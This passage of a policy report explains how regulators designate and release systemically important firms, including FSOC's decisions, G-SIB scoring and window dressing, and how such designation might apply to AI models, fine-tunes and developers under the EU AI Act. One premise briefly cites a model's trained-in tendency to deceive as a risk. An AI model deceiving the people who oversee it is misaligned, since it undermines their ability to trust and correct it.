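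FSOC had earlier feared that AIG would be forced to sell assets if many customers cashed in their policies early. In 2017 AIG still had many policies that allowed this. According to FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* for the decision, the council had since looked further at why policyholders keep or surrender their policies and at how they had behaved in the past. It concluded that forced sales would probably be smaller than it had once thought.

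The Financial Stability Oversight Council voted 6–3 to rescind AIG's designation, according to the law firm Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017). The dissenters gave their reasons in the council's *Views of Financial Stability Oversight Council Members Regarding Rescission of Determination*. Martin Gruenberg, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, argued that policyholders could still withdraw their money as easily as in 2013 and that AIG's total assets had fallen only slightly. He also objected that the new analysis relied on the failures of much smaller insurers in milder conditions. Richard Cordray, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, contrasted AIG with GE Capital, which had deliberately reduced its risks, and wrote that AIG had become smaller "simply because its business model blew up".

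Melvin Watt, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, did not dispute the finding on the distress ground, but he objected that FSOC had never separately asked whether AIG's activities could pose a threat even if the company stayed healthy. He also thought the vote had failed. One of the ten voting members had recused himself, and the chairperson decided that six votes out of nine were enough. Watt believed that the law required seven out of ten. Mark McWatters, who chaired the credit union regulator, disagreed, reasoning that a member who cannot take part in a matter is not "then serving" for it. A supermajority rule should specify whether recused members count.

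Prudential had grown since its designation, with total assets rising 17%, from $709 billion at the end of 2012 to $832 billion at the end of 2017, although its leverage fell from 11.6 to 9.7. In its *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* (2018) for releasing the company, FSOC acknowledged that parts of Prudential's business had not changed materially and that its dealings in financial markets looked much the same overall. The council relied heavily on a new analysis of forced sales, similar to the one it had used for AIG. It also cited New Jersey's new powers to supervise the whole insurance group.

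The October 2018 decision was unanimous, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The last SIFI falls* (2018). Watt voted for it but repeated that FSOC should examine both grounds separately (FSOC, 2018). Outside the council, Kress called the release both unwise and illegal in a law review essay, *The Last SIFI*. Section 113 gives only the company a right to sue, so a critic who thinks FSOC wrongly released it has no equivalent route to court.

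### Three reasons to release a company

A regulator may lift a company's designation because the company has changed, because the evidence about it has changed, or because the regulator's own view has changed. Suppose FSOC had designated Harrow Finance, the hypothetical lender, because it feared that Harrow's short-term lenders would all refuse to renew their loans. Harrow might replace those loans with five-year bonds. Researchers might find that lenders to similar companies had kept renewing through earlier crises. Or a new council might raise the threshold for a threat from significant to severe damage to the economy.

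To help separate these reasons, the regulator can apply its original method to Harrow as it is now, and its current method to Harrow as it was when designated. If Harrow would now avoid designation under the original method, it has changed enough to justify its release. If it would avoid designation only under the current method, and would also have done so when it was designated, then its own changes did not decide the matter. The regulator should then be able to name the new facts behind the current method, and if it cannot, the release reflects a change in its view.

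GE Capital is a clear case of a company that changed, because FSOC was still using its 2012 guidance and the risks it had identified in 2013 had shrunk dramatically. For Prudential, new evidence seems to have mattered most. American Action Forum's *The Unravelling of FSOC* (2018) observed that the council stopped short of admitting that it should never have designated the company. But if FSOC was right in 2018 about how policyholders behave, much of its reasoning would also have applied in 2013.

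Members of the AIG majority gave all three reasons. McWatters credited changes at the company, writing that the designation "has had its intended effect", but he also praised the staff's more careful analysis of forced sales. Keith Noreika, the acting Comptroller of the Currency, objected to singling out individual companies and was glad that FSOC was "getting out of that line of business". The release required six votes, so it depended on members who disagreed about the reasons for it.

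The regulator's next step should depend on why it lifted the designation. If the company changed, the regulator should check that it does not change back. If new evidence emerged, the regulator should reconsider every company it judged on the old evidence and publish enough for others to check the result. FSOC did not publish enough about AIG or Prudential, because it redacted the value of the policies that customers could cash in. If the regulator changed its view, it should say so and explain why, as Judge Collyer expected of FSOC when it designated MetLife. The same reasoning applies to AI. A model may get a lower risk rating because its developer changed the model, because a better test exists or because officials have become more tolerant of the risk.

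The rules for re-evaluation can also favour one of these reasons for lifting a designation. FSOC concentrated on material changes since its last review. Roy Woodall, the council's insurance expert, voted to release AIG but thought this focus might be inconsistent with the statute, under which the test is whether the company could pose a threat now. If a regulator considers only changes, a company it designated by mistake may never have its designation lifted, because it has nothing to fix. A fresh assessment avoids this problem but lets each new set of officials undo earlier decisions without any new facts.

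### A working incentive or a loss of oversight

GE Capital is the best evidence that the possibility of release gives companies a useful incentive. It began discussing its plans with the staff of FSOC's members early in 2015, around the time it announced the sales, so it probably had release in mind. FindKnowDo's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital* quotes a statement in which Lew called designation a "two-way process". In *FSOC's De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank* (2016), Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, took the release as proof that the law was working.

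Designation may not have been the main reason General Electric left most of its finance business, though. The company told investors it was leaving because of the changed market for finance companies that borrow from large investors, signs that other owners would value the assets more, good conditions for selling, and the benefits of focusing on its industrial business. It did not list designation as a reason. Some of the risk also moved elsewhere. The largest transaction turned Synchrony, a consumer lender with $87 billion of assets, into a separate company. Whether the whole financial system became safer depends partly on how the new owners funded what they bought.

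The evidence for a loss of oversight is strongest for the two insurers, because both kept the large stock of withdrawable policies that had worried FSOC in 2013. Gelzinis (2017) argued in *Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake* that AIG had not fundamentally changed, even though it was much smaller than during the crisis. Woodall also remained concerned about some of AIG's annuities and about how closely regulators would watch them once its designation was lifted. The loss was smaller than it might have been because the Federal Reserve had never completed its capital standards for insurers, so lifting the designations mainly ended the Fed's supervision of each group as a whole.

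The survival of these companies since then does little to settle the question. In the earlier example, a company with a 0.4% chance of failing each year was worth designating, and one with a 0.2% chance was not. Over eight years, the first has about a 97% chance of surviving and the second about 98%. It would be more useful to know whether the companies started to rely more on short-term funding or withdrawable policies after FSOC released them.

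## How the largest banks are rescored every year

FSOC took 17 months to designate MetLife, whereas international banking supervisors rescore the world's largest banks together once a year. Each bank reports the same set of figures, and a formula turns them into a score. The score determines whether the bank counts as a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and how much extra capital it must hold. Moving a bank into a different class is therefore routine, but banks have a reason to look smaller on the day their figures are measured.

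### From a balance sheet to a score

The formula has five categories, each worth a fifth of the score. The totals below, for the end of 2024, come from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*.

| Category | What banks report | Example of a sample total |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | €112 trillion |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | €27 trillion of claims |
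| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, securities issued | €11 trillion of lending |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held in custody, underwriting, trading volume | €3,449 trillion of payments |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale | €716 trillion of derivatives |

For each indicator, the committee adds up the figures of all the banks in its main sample, chiefly the 75 largest in the world, and works out each bank's share. It expresses the share in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank with 2.5% of the sample's derivatives gets 250 for that indicator. The bank's score is then

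score = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + *S*₃ + *S*₄ + *S*₅) / 5,

where each *S* is the weighted average of the bank's shares within one category. A bank that did all the sample's business would score 10,000, apart from the effect of a cap on substitutability. The cap is 500, because a few banks dominate custody and payments. A bank with 12% of everything in that category would otherwise get 1,200 for it, which would add 240 points to its final score. With the cap, the category adds 100.

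The committee rounds the score to a whole number and classes a bank as a G-SIB if it reaches 130. Scores from 130 up are divided into 100-point buckets, and a bank's bucket determines its surcharge. The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans much more heavily than safe assets such as government bonds. The bank must meet it with common equity, which is mostly shareholders' money. The last column follows 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest list.

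| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

The Basel Committee deliberately leaves the top bucket empty. In the 2013 version of the method, that bucket carries a 3.5% surcharge, which the committee's *Global systemically important banks* describes as an incentive for banks not to become even more systemically important.

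A bank with 2.5% of the sample total in every category scores 250, which puts it in bucket 2. If it trims its year-end figures to 2.2% of the total, it scores 220 and drops to bucket 1. With risk-weighted assets of $1 trillion, its surcharge falls from $15 billion to $10 billion. The bank can lend against the $5 billion it no longer needs or return it to shareholders, even if it goes back to its usual size in January.

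### What a relative score can and cannot detect

Because the score measures shares, a bank that grows at the same pace as the others keeps the same score. The sample's total exposures rose by 69% between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, but the committee has kept the cut-off and bucket thresholds it set using end-2012 data.

This also means that if every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives, no score would change, though the financial system might be much more dangerous. A regulator that ranked AI models only against one another would likewise miss an improvement shared by all of them.

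Each bank's score also depends on what the others report. If every bank trimmed its figures by 12% at year-end, no bank's score would change. If all but one did, that bank would look more important than it is. A bank with a true share of 2.26% belongs in bucket 1, but if its rivals' trimming cuts the sample totals by 3%, its score rises to 233, which moves it into bucket 2. An honest bank may therefore feel it has to trim too. The Basel Committee notes that correcting a mistake in one bank's data also changes the scores of all the banks in the sample.

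### The yearly cycle

According to the Basel Committee (2025), the scores use figures from the end of each bank's previous financial year, which national authorities check first. The committee reviews the data from June to August. In November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, publishes the list. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) gave November 2026 as the date of the next list, so banks knew a year ahead when their classification would next be reviewed.

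The 2026 list, published on November 25, contained the same 29 banks as the year before, but two changed buckets. BNP Paribas moved from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and MUFG moved from bucket 2 to bucket 1. Walker (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that BNP Paribas's surcharge will rise to 2% and MUFG's will fall to 1%. The FSB attributed the changes mainly to the banks' own business, and 第一财经 reported that the complexity indicators had the largest effect on scores.

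Under the Basel rules, a bank that moves up has 12 months to meet the higher requirement, since raising billions in capital takes time, while a bank that moves down is released from the old requirement immediately unless its national authority delays the release. This favors banks, but a rise in systemic importance can go without matching capital for about two years, because supervisors take most of a year to process the figures and the bank then has another year to raise the money.

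### Window dressing

Banks can temporarily shrink their reported figures around a measurement date, a practice called window dressing. Some figures are much easier to shrink than others. A bank can't call in its mortgages for the last week of December, but it can decline to renew short-term loans to other financial firms or cancel derivatives.

Derivatives are an especially convenient way to lower the score because the formula counts their notional amount, the sum on which the two sides calculate their payments. If a bank has agreed to pay a fixed interest rate on €1 billion in one contract and to receive a fixed rate on the same amount in another, the two contracts largely offset each other but add €2 billion to the total. Cancelling both lowers the score and hardly changes the bank's exposure to interest rates.

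A bank with 2.33% of every total scores 233. Derivatives make up one-fifteenth of the score, so to get down to 229 through derivatives alone, the bank would have to remove about €3.8 trillion of its €16.7 trillion in notional contracts. That is a large reduction, but the bank could make it without turning away any borrowers. The bank that scores 250 could not reach 229 this way, because its derivatives contribute less than 17 points. It would also have to shrink something else.

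Reported figures also fall at year-end for other reasons. Trading slows over the holidays, customers adjust their accounts, and some taxes and levies are based on figures from the same date. Researchers usually separate the surcharge's effect from the ordinary December decline by comparing banks that have a lot to gain from a lower score with banks that have little. If derivatives fell by 8% at the first group and 4% at the second, the surcharge might account for half of the first group's decline.

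*Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, a 2019 working paper by Behn and co-authors at the European Central Bank, found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end and so lowered their surcharges. The reductions were larger at banks with stronger incentives to lower their scores and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust, a pattern that a general holiday slowdown would not obviously produce.

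In a 2021 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik estimated how much window dressing affected the classification of EU banks. According to BusinessLIVE's *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024), they found that up to 13 EU banks would have faced closer supervision and higher capital requirements without window dressing. Even as an upper estimate, 13 is a large number for a system that lists only about 30 banks worldwide.

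The committee's own researchers, Naylor, Corrias and Welz, followed in 2024 with *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, which drew on a quantitative impact study, an exercise in which banks give supervisors additional data to help them estimate a rule's effect. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*, the researchers found that window dressing explained around half of the year-end contractions they observed at G-SIBs, and that the adjustments were particularly large in derivatives.

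GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three trade associations whose members include the banks subject to the surcharges, told the committee in their reply that they did not believe it had "robust evidence of such behaviour". They have a point about motive, since on the committee's own numbers about half of the contraction has some other cause. But if a bank is regularly smaller on December 31 than during the rest of the year, a score taken on that date understates its importance whatever the cause, so the case for changing the measurement does not depend on motive.

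Banks also responded in ways that supervisors wanted. According to BusinessLIVE, the committee studied the framework's first decade and found that G-SIBs' role had shrunk in every category of systemic importance. Some of that may be cosmetic, because the scores are based on year-end figures. But a bank that permanently reduces its derivatives to save capital is doing what the surcharge is meant to encourage. The difficulty is rewarding this without also rewarding a bank that shrinks its balance sheet for one week at year-end.

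### Averaging over the year

The most direct remedy is to measure banks on more days. In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that the committee asked about month-end, quarter-end and daily averages and preferred daily ones.

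The earlier example shows why. The bank normally scores 250, and it shrinks to 220 for the last five days of December.

| Measurement | Resulting score | Bucket |
|---|---|---|
| December 31 only | 220 | 1 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 242.5 | 2 |
| Average of twelve month-ends | 247.5 | 2 |
| Average of all days | 249.6 | 2 |

Shrinking for one week no longer gets the bank into bucket 1 under any of the averages. The bank could still score 220 by shrinking at all four quarter-ends under a quarterly average, or at all twelve month-ends under a monthly one, though the monthly average makes this more troublesome and expensive. Under a daily average, it would have to stay at 220 for about 250 days of the year, which would require it to actually be a smaller bank.

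Daily figures cost more to produce and check, particularly for indicators a bank has never had to calculate daily. A mixed approach can limit that cost. According to Forvis Mazars' *U.S. Reg Capital Framework*, the US proposal of March 2026 would have banks report several indicators as daily or monthly averages and calculate their scores from averages for the calendar year.

The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on window dressing on October 16, more than two and a half years after it proposed them. On the same day it opened a consultation on the whole G-SIB methodology. Banks outside the main sample must currently report their data if their exposures exceed €200 billion, although they do not receive a score. One possible change is to raise that threshold to €350 billion. Walker (2026) calculated in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that this would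 exempt 24 banks, or 60% of the group. The change would reduce the reporting burden, but supervisors would know less about the banks most likely to join the main sample later.

### Narrower buckets

Another remedy is to make each step smaller, which reduces what is called the cliff effect. The bank in the example gains $5 billion because its 30-point drop crosses a line, while a bank that drops from 320 to 290 gains nothing.

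The Federal Reserve has proposed surcharge bands that rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points (Jones Day, *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, 2026). If a 100-point bucket with a step of 0.5 percentage points became five 20-point bands, crossing a line would change the capital required of a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets by $1 billion instead of $5 billion. The bank would then have much less reason to fight over a single point of its score.

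Banks still have an incentive to shrink under narrow bands. With the wide buckets, a 30-point reduction takes a bank across a line about 30% of the time and saves $5 billion when it does, for an average of $1.5 billion. With the narrow bands, the same reduction always crosses one line and half the time crosses two, so the average saving is the same. But more banks would gain from the reduction, so a regulator that narrowed the bands and still measured only once a year could find more banks window dressing, each for a smaller saving. Narrow bands mainly keep small and possibly accidental differences in a score from having large consequences.

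### The US version and its latest revision

American G-SIBs calculate two scores and must meet the higher of the two resulting capital surcharges. Method 1 follows the Basel formula. Method 2 replaces substitutability with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, which can dry up in a crisis. It also multiplies a bank's figures by fixed coefficients, whereas the Basel formula divides them by the total for all banks in the sample. A bank's method 2 score therefore rises every year even if the bank grows only as fast as the economy.

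By late 2026, six US banks faced higher surcharges at home than under the Basel table, and the gap was the widest on record (Walker, 2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*). Part of the gap is deliberate, because the United States chose a stricter rule, but growth alone can widen it without anyone deciding that banks should hold more capital.

The Federal Reserve proposed to change the coefficients to reflect developments since it set them, and then to adjust them each year for inflation and real economic growth. It would also measure short-term funding differently and replace some single-date figures with averages. Jones Day reports that the average surcharge would fall from 2.7% to 2.3%, a reduction of $4 billion for every $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. The package would make scores harder to manipulate and lower the requirement, and someone could reasonably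 support the first change and oppose the second. A bank that loses its year-end advantage may still have a lower surcharge overall.

The Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize the rule at the start of December 2026, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported after testimony by Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision.

### Room for judgement

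The Basel method also lets supervisors override the formula and place a bank in a higher or lower bucket than its score alone would give it. In principle, they could use this power to place a bank that shrinks every December in the bucket that matches its usual size.

The framework allows overrides only in exceptional cases. Frequent overrides would bring back disputes like the one between FSOC and MetLife. Supervisors have also used judgement in banks' favour. Since 2022 the committee has calculated a second set of scores for large banks in the European banking union that treats the union as a single jurisdiction, and supervisors can use those scores to put a bank in a lower bucket. Judgement is useful for correcting a known flaw in the formula, as in that case, but it is a poor defence against window dressing because supervisors would have to prove each year why a particular bank had shrunk.

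### Bunching below asset thresholds

Averaging keeps a bank from avoiding a threshold by shrinking for a few days, but a bank can still stay below the threshold permanently by limiting its growth. The Dodd-Frank Act originally applied its stricter standards to bank holding companies with $50 billion or more in assets, and other duties began at $10 billion. Regulators generally compared a bank's average assets over four quarters with the $50 billion threshold. New York Community Bancorp kept its assets slightly below $50 billion for several years and passed that figure in 2018, after Congress had raised the threshold.

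A single bank may have many reasons for not growing, so economists detect bunching by comparing the number of banks just below a threshold with the number they would expect from a smooth distribution of bank sizes. If the distribution predicts 20 banks between $9 billion and $10 billion and 17 between $10 billion and $11 billion, but the actual numbers are 27 and 10, about seven banks have probably limited their growth to stay below $10 billion.

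Alvero, Ando and Xiao applied this reasoning to US banks in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*. They estimated what the Dodd-Frank rules cost from the distortion in bank sizes around the thresholds. A bank that gives up profitable growth to avoid a rule shows roughly how expensive it thinks the rule is. The estimated costs were substantial but well below those the banks had reported. That finding is useful to any regulator who has to judge a firm's own claims about what a rule costs it. The evidence is probably firmer at the $10 billion threshold than at the $50 billion one, because so few American banks are near the higher figure.

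In 2018 Congress raised the main asset threshold for stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. It freed banks below $100 billion from most of those standards and let the Federal Reserve decide which ones to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Banks no longer had a reason to stay just below $50 billion, but Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, faced lighter requirements than it would have under the original law. When the bank failed in March 2023, the authorities treated it as systemically important even though it was below the main threshold. That weekend they invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all its depositors. It is uncertain whether the old standards would have saved the bank, since its main weaknesses were losses on long-term bonds and depositors who could withdraw their money within hours.

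A fixed dollar threshold also becomes stricter as the economy grows. If the economy grows by 5% a year in cash terms, a $250 billion threshold is equivalent after ten years to one of about $153 billion at the start, so it catches banks that have not become any more important. Bautzer (2026), in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*, reported in June that banks hoped regulators would link the triggers for tougher capital rules to economic growth. By December the Federal Reserve was considering adjusting the dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years, according to EconoTimes. Indexing would spare a bank that grows only as fast as the economy, but a faster-growing bank would still reach the threshold and would have the same reason to stop just short of it.

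## Choosing what to designate: model, modified model, product or developer

An AI regulator must choose what to designate before it sets a threshold: a particular set of weights, the family of versions that descend from one model, a deployed product with its tools and safeguards, or the company that develops the model. Asset thresholds work for banks partly because people generally agree on what a bank is. A bank has a name, a balance sheet and directors, and it remains the same company when it changes its lending.

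### Four possible objects

Suppose a regulator designated Wren, the hypothetical open-weight model, when its developer released it in March. In April a security company fine-tuned a copy on hacking exercises, and in May an independent programmer published a scaffold for it.

A designation of the weights would be exact, since a computer can quickly check whether two files are identical, but it would be easy to evade. The security company's version is a different file, so it falls outside the designation, as would a copy with one number changed. The scaffold does not change the file, so the designation still applies, but nothing prompts the regulator to look at Wren again.

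A great many files would also need to be classified. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, point out that a deployed fine-tuned model often comes from a new training run, because fine-tuning services repeat the same procedure on each customer's data. When they trained one small language model 59 times to spot false answers, changing only the random seed, about one run in five fell below the required standard. They studied ordinary failures, not dangerous capabilities, but their result suggests that a test of one file may be weak evidence about others produced by the same procedure.

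A designation of the family would cover Wren and its later versions. This suits a developer that updates its own model every few weeks, because the regulator doesn't need to make a new decision each time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take this approach to a model's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. They treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, and everything the provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. It is less clear whether a family should include modifications by outsiders. If it includes the security company's fine-tune, Wren's developer may have to answer for a file it has never seen. If not, the fine-tune needs its own designation. The scaffold is not a version of the model, so the family designation wouldn't cover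 it in either case.

Designating the product would cover a model together with its scaffold, tools and safeguards, which is what a user or an attacker deals with. The May scaffold would create a new product that the regulator could test as a whole. The April fine-tune would not be covered until someone built a product around it. Products also combine parts from several firms, and *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from CERRE, a think tank on European regulation, describes real supply chains as more fluid than the largely linear one the AI Act assumes.

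A change to one product can also affect another. In an example from CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a hospital uses one system to score patients' surgical risk and another to warn staff when patients deteriorate after surgery. The warning system sets its alarms according to the risk score. A planned update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the warning system now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on. It may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

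The regulator could designate Wren's developer, as FSOC designates companies. This would cover everything the developer makes, as well as its security and internal use of AI, and the developer could update Wren as often as it liked without changing class. The designation would not cover the security company or the programmer unless the regulator designated them too.

### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act does not settle who is responsible when someone fine-tunes a general-purpose model, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes. The Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 to fill that gap. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

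Under the guidelines, an outside modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. A fine-tune that uses 10^22 operations reaches only a thousandth of the threshold, even if it changes the model greatly.

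The European Commission chose a relative line in order to treat large and small models alike. For a common type of language model, training compute is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Someone who fine-tunes the whole model on *D*′ tokens uses about 6 × *P* × *D*′ operations. Dividing this by the original compute cancels the size of the model and leaves *D*′/*D*. For ordinary fine-tuning, then, the rule amounts to asking whether the modifier used more than a third as much text as the original developer.

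Training a model with 400 billion weights on 12.5 trillion tokens of text would take 3 × 10^25 operations. The threshold would be about 4.2 trillion tokens, a third of the original training text. A fine-tune of 10^22 operations would use about 4.2 billion tokens, or the text of some 30,000 books, which is probably enough to turn a general model into a specialist in many subjects.

The threshold can also depend on what the modifier knows. If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model above becomes the provider, and takes on a provider's duties, if it cannot find out or estimate the original compute, but not if the developer has published the figure.

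A modifier that exceeds the threshold must document only its own modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. An earlier draft was much stricter about ordinary general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, it would have presumed that anyone who used more than about 3 × 10^21 operations was a provider, so someone who fine-tuned a model with 10^22 operations would have counted.

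There are good reasons to set a high compute threshold for designating modified models. Many fine-tunes only change a model's tone or teach it a company's vocabulary, and testing each one for dangerous capabilities could cost more than the fine-tune itself. A small firm can also usually estimate its compute use without specialist help.

But *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns that this compute-based criterion may miss modifications that change a model's behaviour and risks without much computation. Afdideh and colleagues give two examples: knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering, which adjusts its internal signals as it runs. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would combine a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification introduces or increases a risk.

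The Commission could already do something similar, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. But small firms would have little warning, because the FAQ ties provider status specifically to that figure. The Commission also gives no method for adding up successive modifications. If four firms in turn each add computation equal to 20% of the original amount, none reaches the one-third figure, although together they have added 80%.

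Writing a scaffold involves no training, so it never makes someone the provider of a model. The company that builds a model and scaffold into a product may be the provider of an AI system, while the model's developer remains the provider of the model.

### Substantial modification under Article 25

Article 25 of the AI Act also treats some of those who modify AI systems as providers, but it applies to high-risk systems and, as the law firm Freshfields points out, not directly to general-purpose models. High-risk systems are products that can affect safety or people's rights, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

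Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 25*, a third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment.

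| | One-third rule | Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | General-purpose model | High-risk AI system |
| Test | Compute, as a sign of significant change | Unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change of purpose |
| Can a scaffold alone count? | No | Yes |
| Original provider | Remains provider of the original model | Is no longer provider of that system, but must usually help the new one |
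| Legal force | Non-binding guidelines | Binding law |

A company can come under Article 25 without doing any model training. In one of CERRE's examples, a firm connects to a general-purpose chat system, sends it CVs with a carefully written prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose. In another, a retailer uses software approved for ranking job applicants to choose staff for promotion, and adds attendance records and analysis of video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification.

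The original provider must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. CERRE finds no direct duty on the new provider to tell the original provider about the change, so the original provider may never learn that someone else has become the provider.

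The test in Article 25 depends on the effect of a change, so it suits changes to scaffolds and safeguards better than the one-third rule does. But applying it requires an approved product to compare with the changed one. A general-purpose assistant has usually had no conformity assessment, and an agent, meaning a system that acts with some independence, may end up performing a high-risk task that nobody chose for it. Small updates can also add up to a large change. CERRE suggests that the authorities could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges the added burden.

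The rule has little practical effect yet. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the duties for high-risk systems begin on December 2, 2027 for systems classified by use and on August 2, 2028 for those covered by product regulation.

### Who answers for a modified open-weight model

By June, a customer has given the fine-tuned Wren a scaffold and internet access, and the combined system can break into servers. Wren's original training used 5 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, so its developer has no duty to test for dangerous capabilities. The security company used 10^19 operations to fine-tune it, far below a third of the original compute. The customer trained nothing, and breaking into servers is not obviously on the AI Act's list of high-risk purposes. Unless the Commission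 designates Wren itself, the Act apparently requires nobody to test the June system for hacking ability.

The developer of a larger open-weight model would have more to do. If the model has systemic risk, the European Commission expects the developer to assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, even if it releases the model under an open licence. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications, although the Commission does not say so explicitly.

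The original developer is the easiest party to find, usually has the most money and expertise, and alone can decide whether to release the weights. But once it has released them, it cannot see or stop what others do with them. Holding it responsible for every modification might end open releases, including harmless ones. Whoever modifies the model knows what they changed and why, but they may be anonymous, based abroad or acting with criminal intent.

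Regulators also lack basic information about modifiers. Choi and colleagues sampled from the 5,000 most downloaded fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Basic training settings appeared in only 65% of the documents describing randomly chosen models, and in 34% of those describing the 100 most downloaded. Officials often could not even estimate from these documents whether a fine-tune had crossed the one-third line. Sites like Hugging Face may be better placed to help, since they could require more information or remove a dangerous file, though not the copies people had already downloaded. CERRE calls such platforms influential intermediaries that the AI Act barely addresses.

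Dividing responsibility by what each party controls seems fairest. Before release, the developer would test what a competent attacker could do with the weights, including by fine-tuning them. The modifier would be responsible for capabilities it adds and distributes, and the platform for responding when someone reports a dangerous file. Ordinary criminal law still has to deal with malicious modifiers who publish nothing, whom this division doesn't cover.

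### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to focus on large developers. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Training compute is becoming a worse guide to risk as scaffolding and computation per answer matter more, and nobody has found a better property of models to use instead.
2. Dangerous behaviour itself is not yet a workable trigger. Experts disagree about how to recognise and measure it, and developers would have a reason not to look for it.
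3. Regulating uses puts the burden on people who generally cannot detect or fix a flaw that arose in training, such as a tendency to deceive.
4. Some risks do not come from any single model. A spy may steal a valuable algorithm, or someone may combine a capable agent that lacks biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it.
5. The companies at the frontier are few, perhaps five to ten in the United States, and they change more slowly than their models.

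They conclude that a company's characteristics should determine whether the law applies, and that the company's duties should extend to its risky activities as a whole. Their sample rule applies automatically, without a designation, to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one.

This approach avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A covered developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found in its models. It would also report major decisions likely to increase capabilities substantially, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that someone would still have to judge what counts as a substantial increase.

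The fourth premise is the strongest argument for duties that cover the whole company, but it doesn't require a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid in which training one sufficiently large model would bring the whole company under the law. The first premise, taken alone, supports regulating products as much as it supports regulating companies, because a test of the whole product would include its scaffolding.

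The hardest case for Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is a small firm with a dangerous model. If a start-up spends $50 million and produces a model that can help design a pathogen, the sample rule imposes no duties on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the leading companies, and they admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, which is probably right, but those rules would not cover the start-up.

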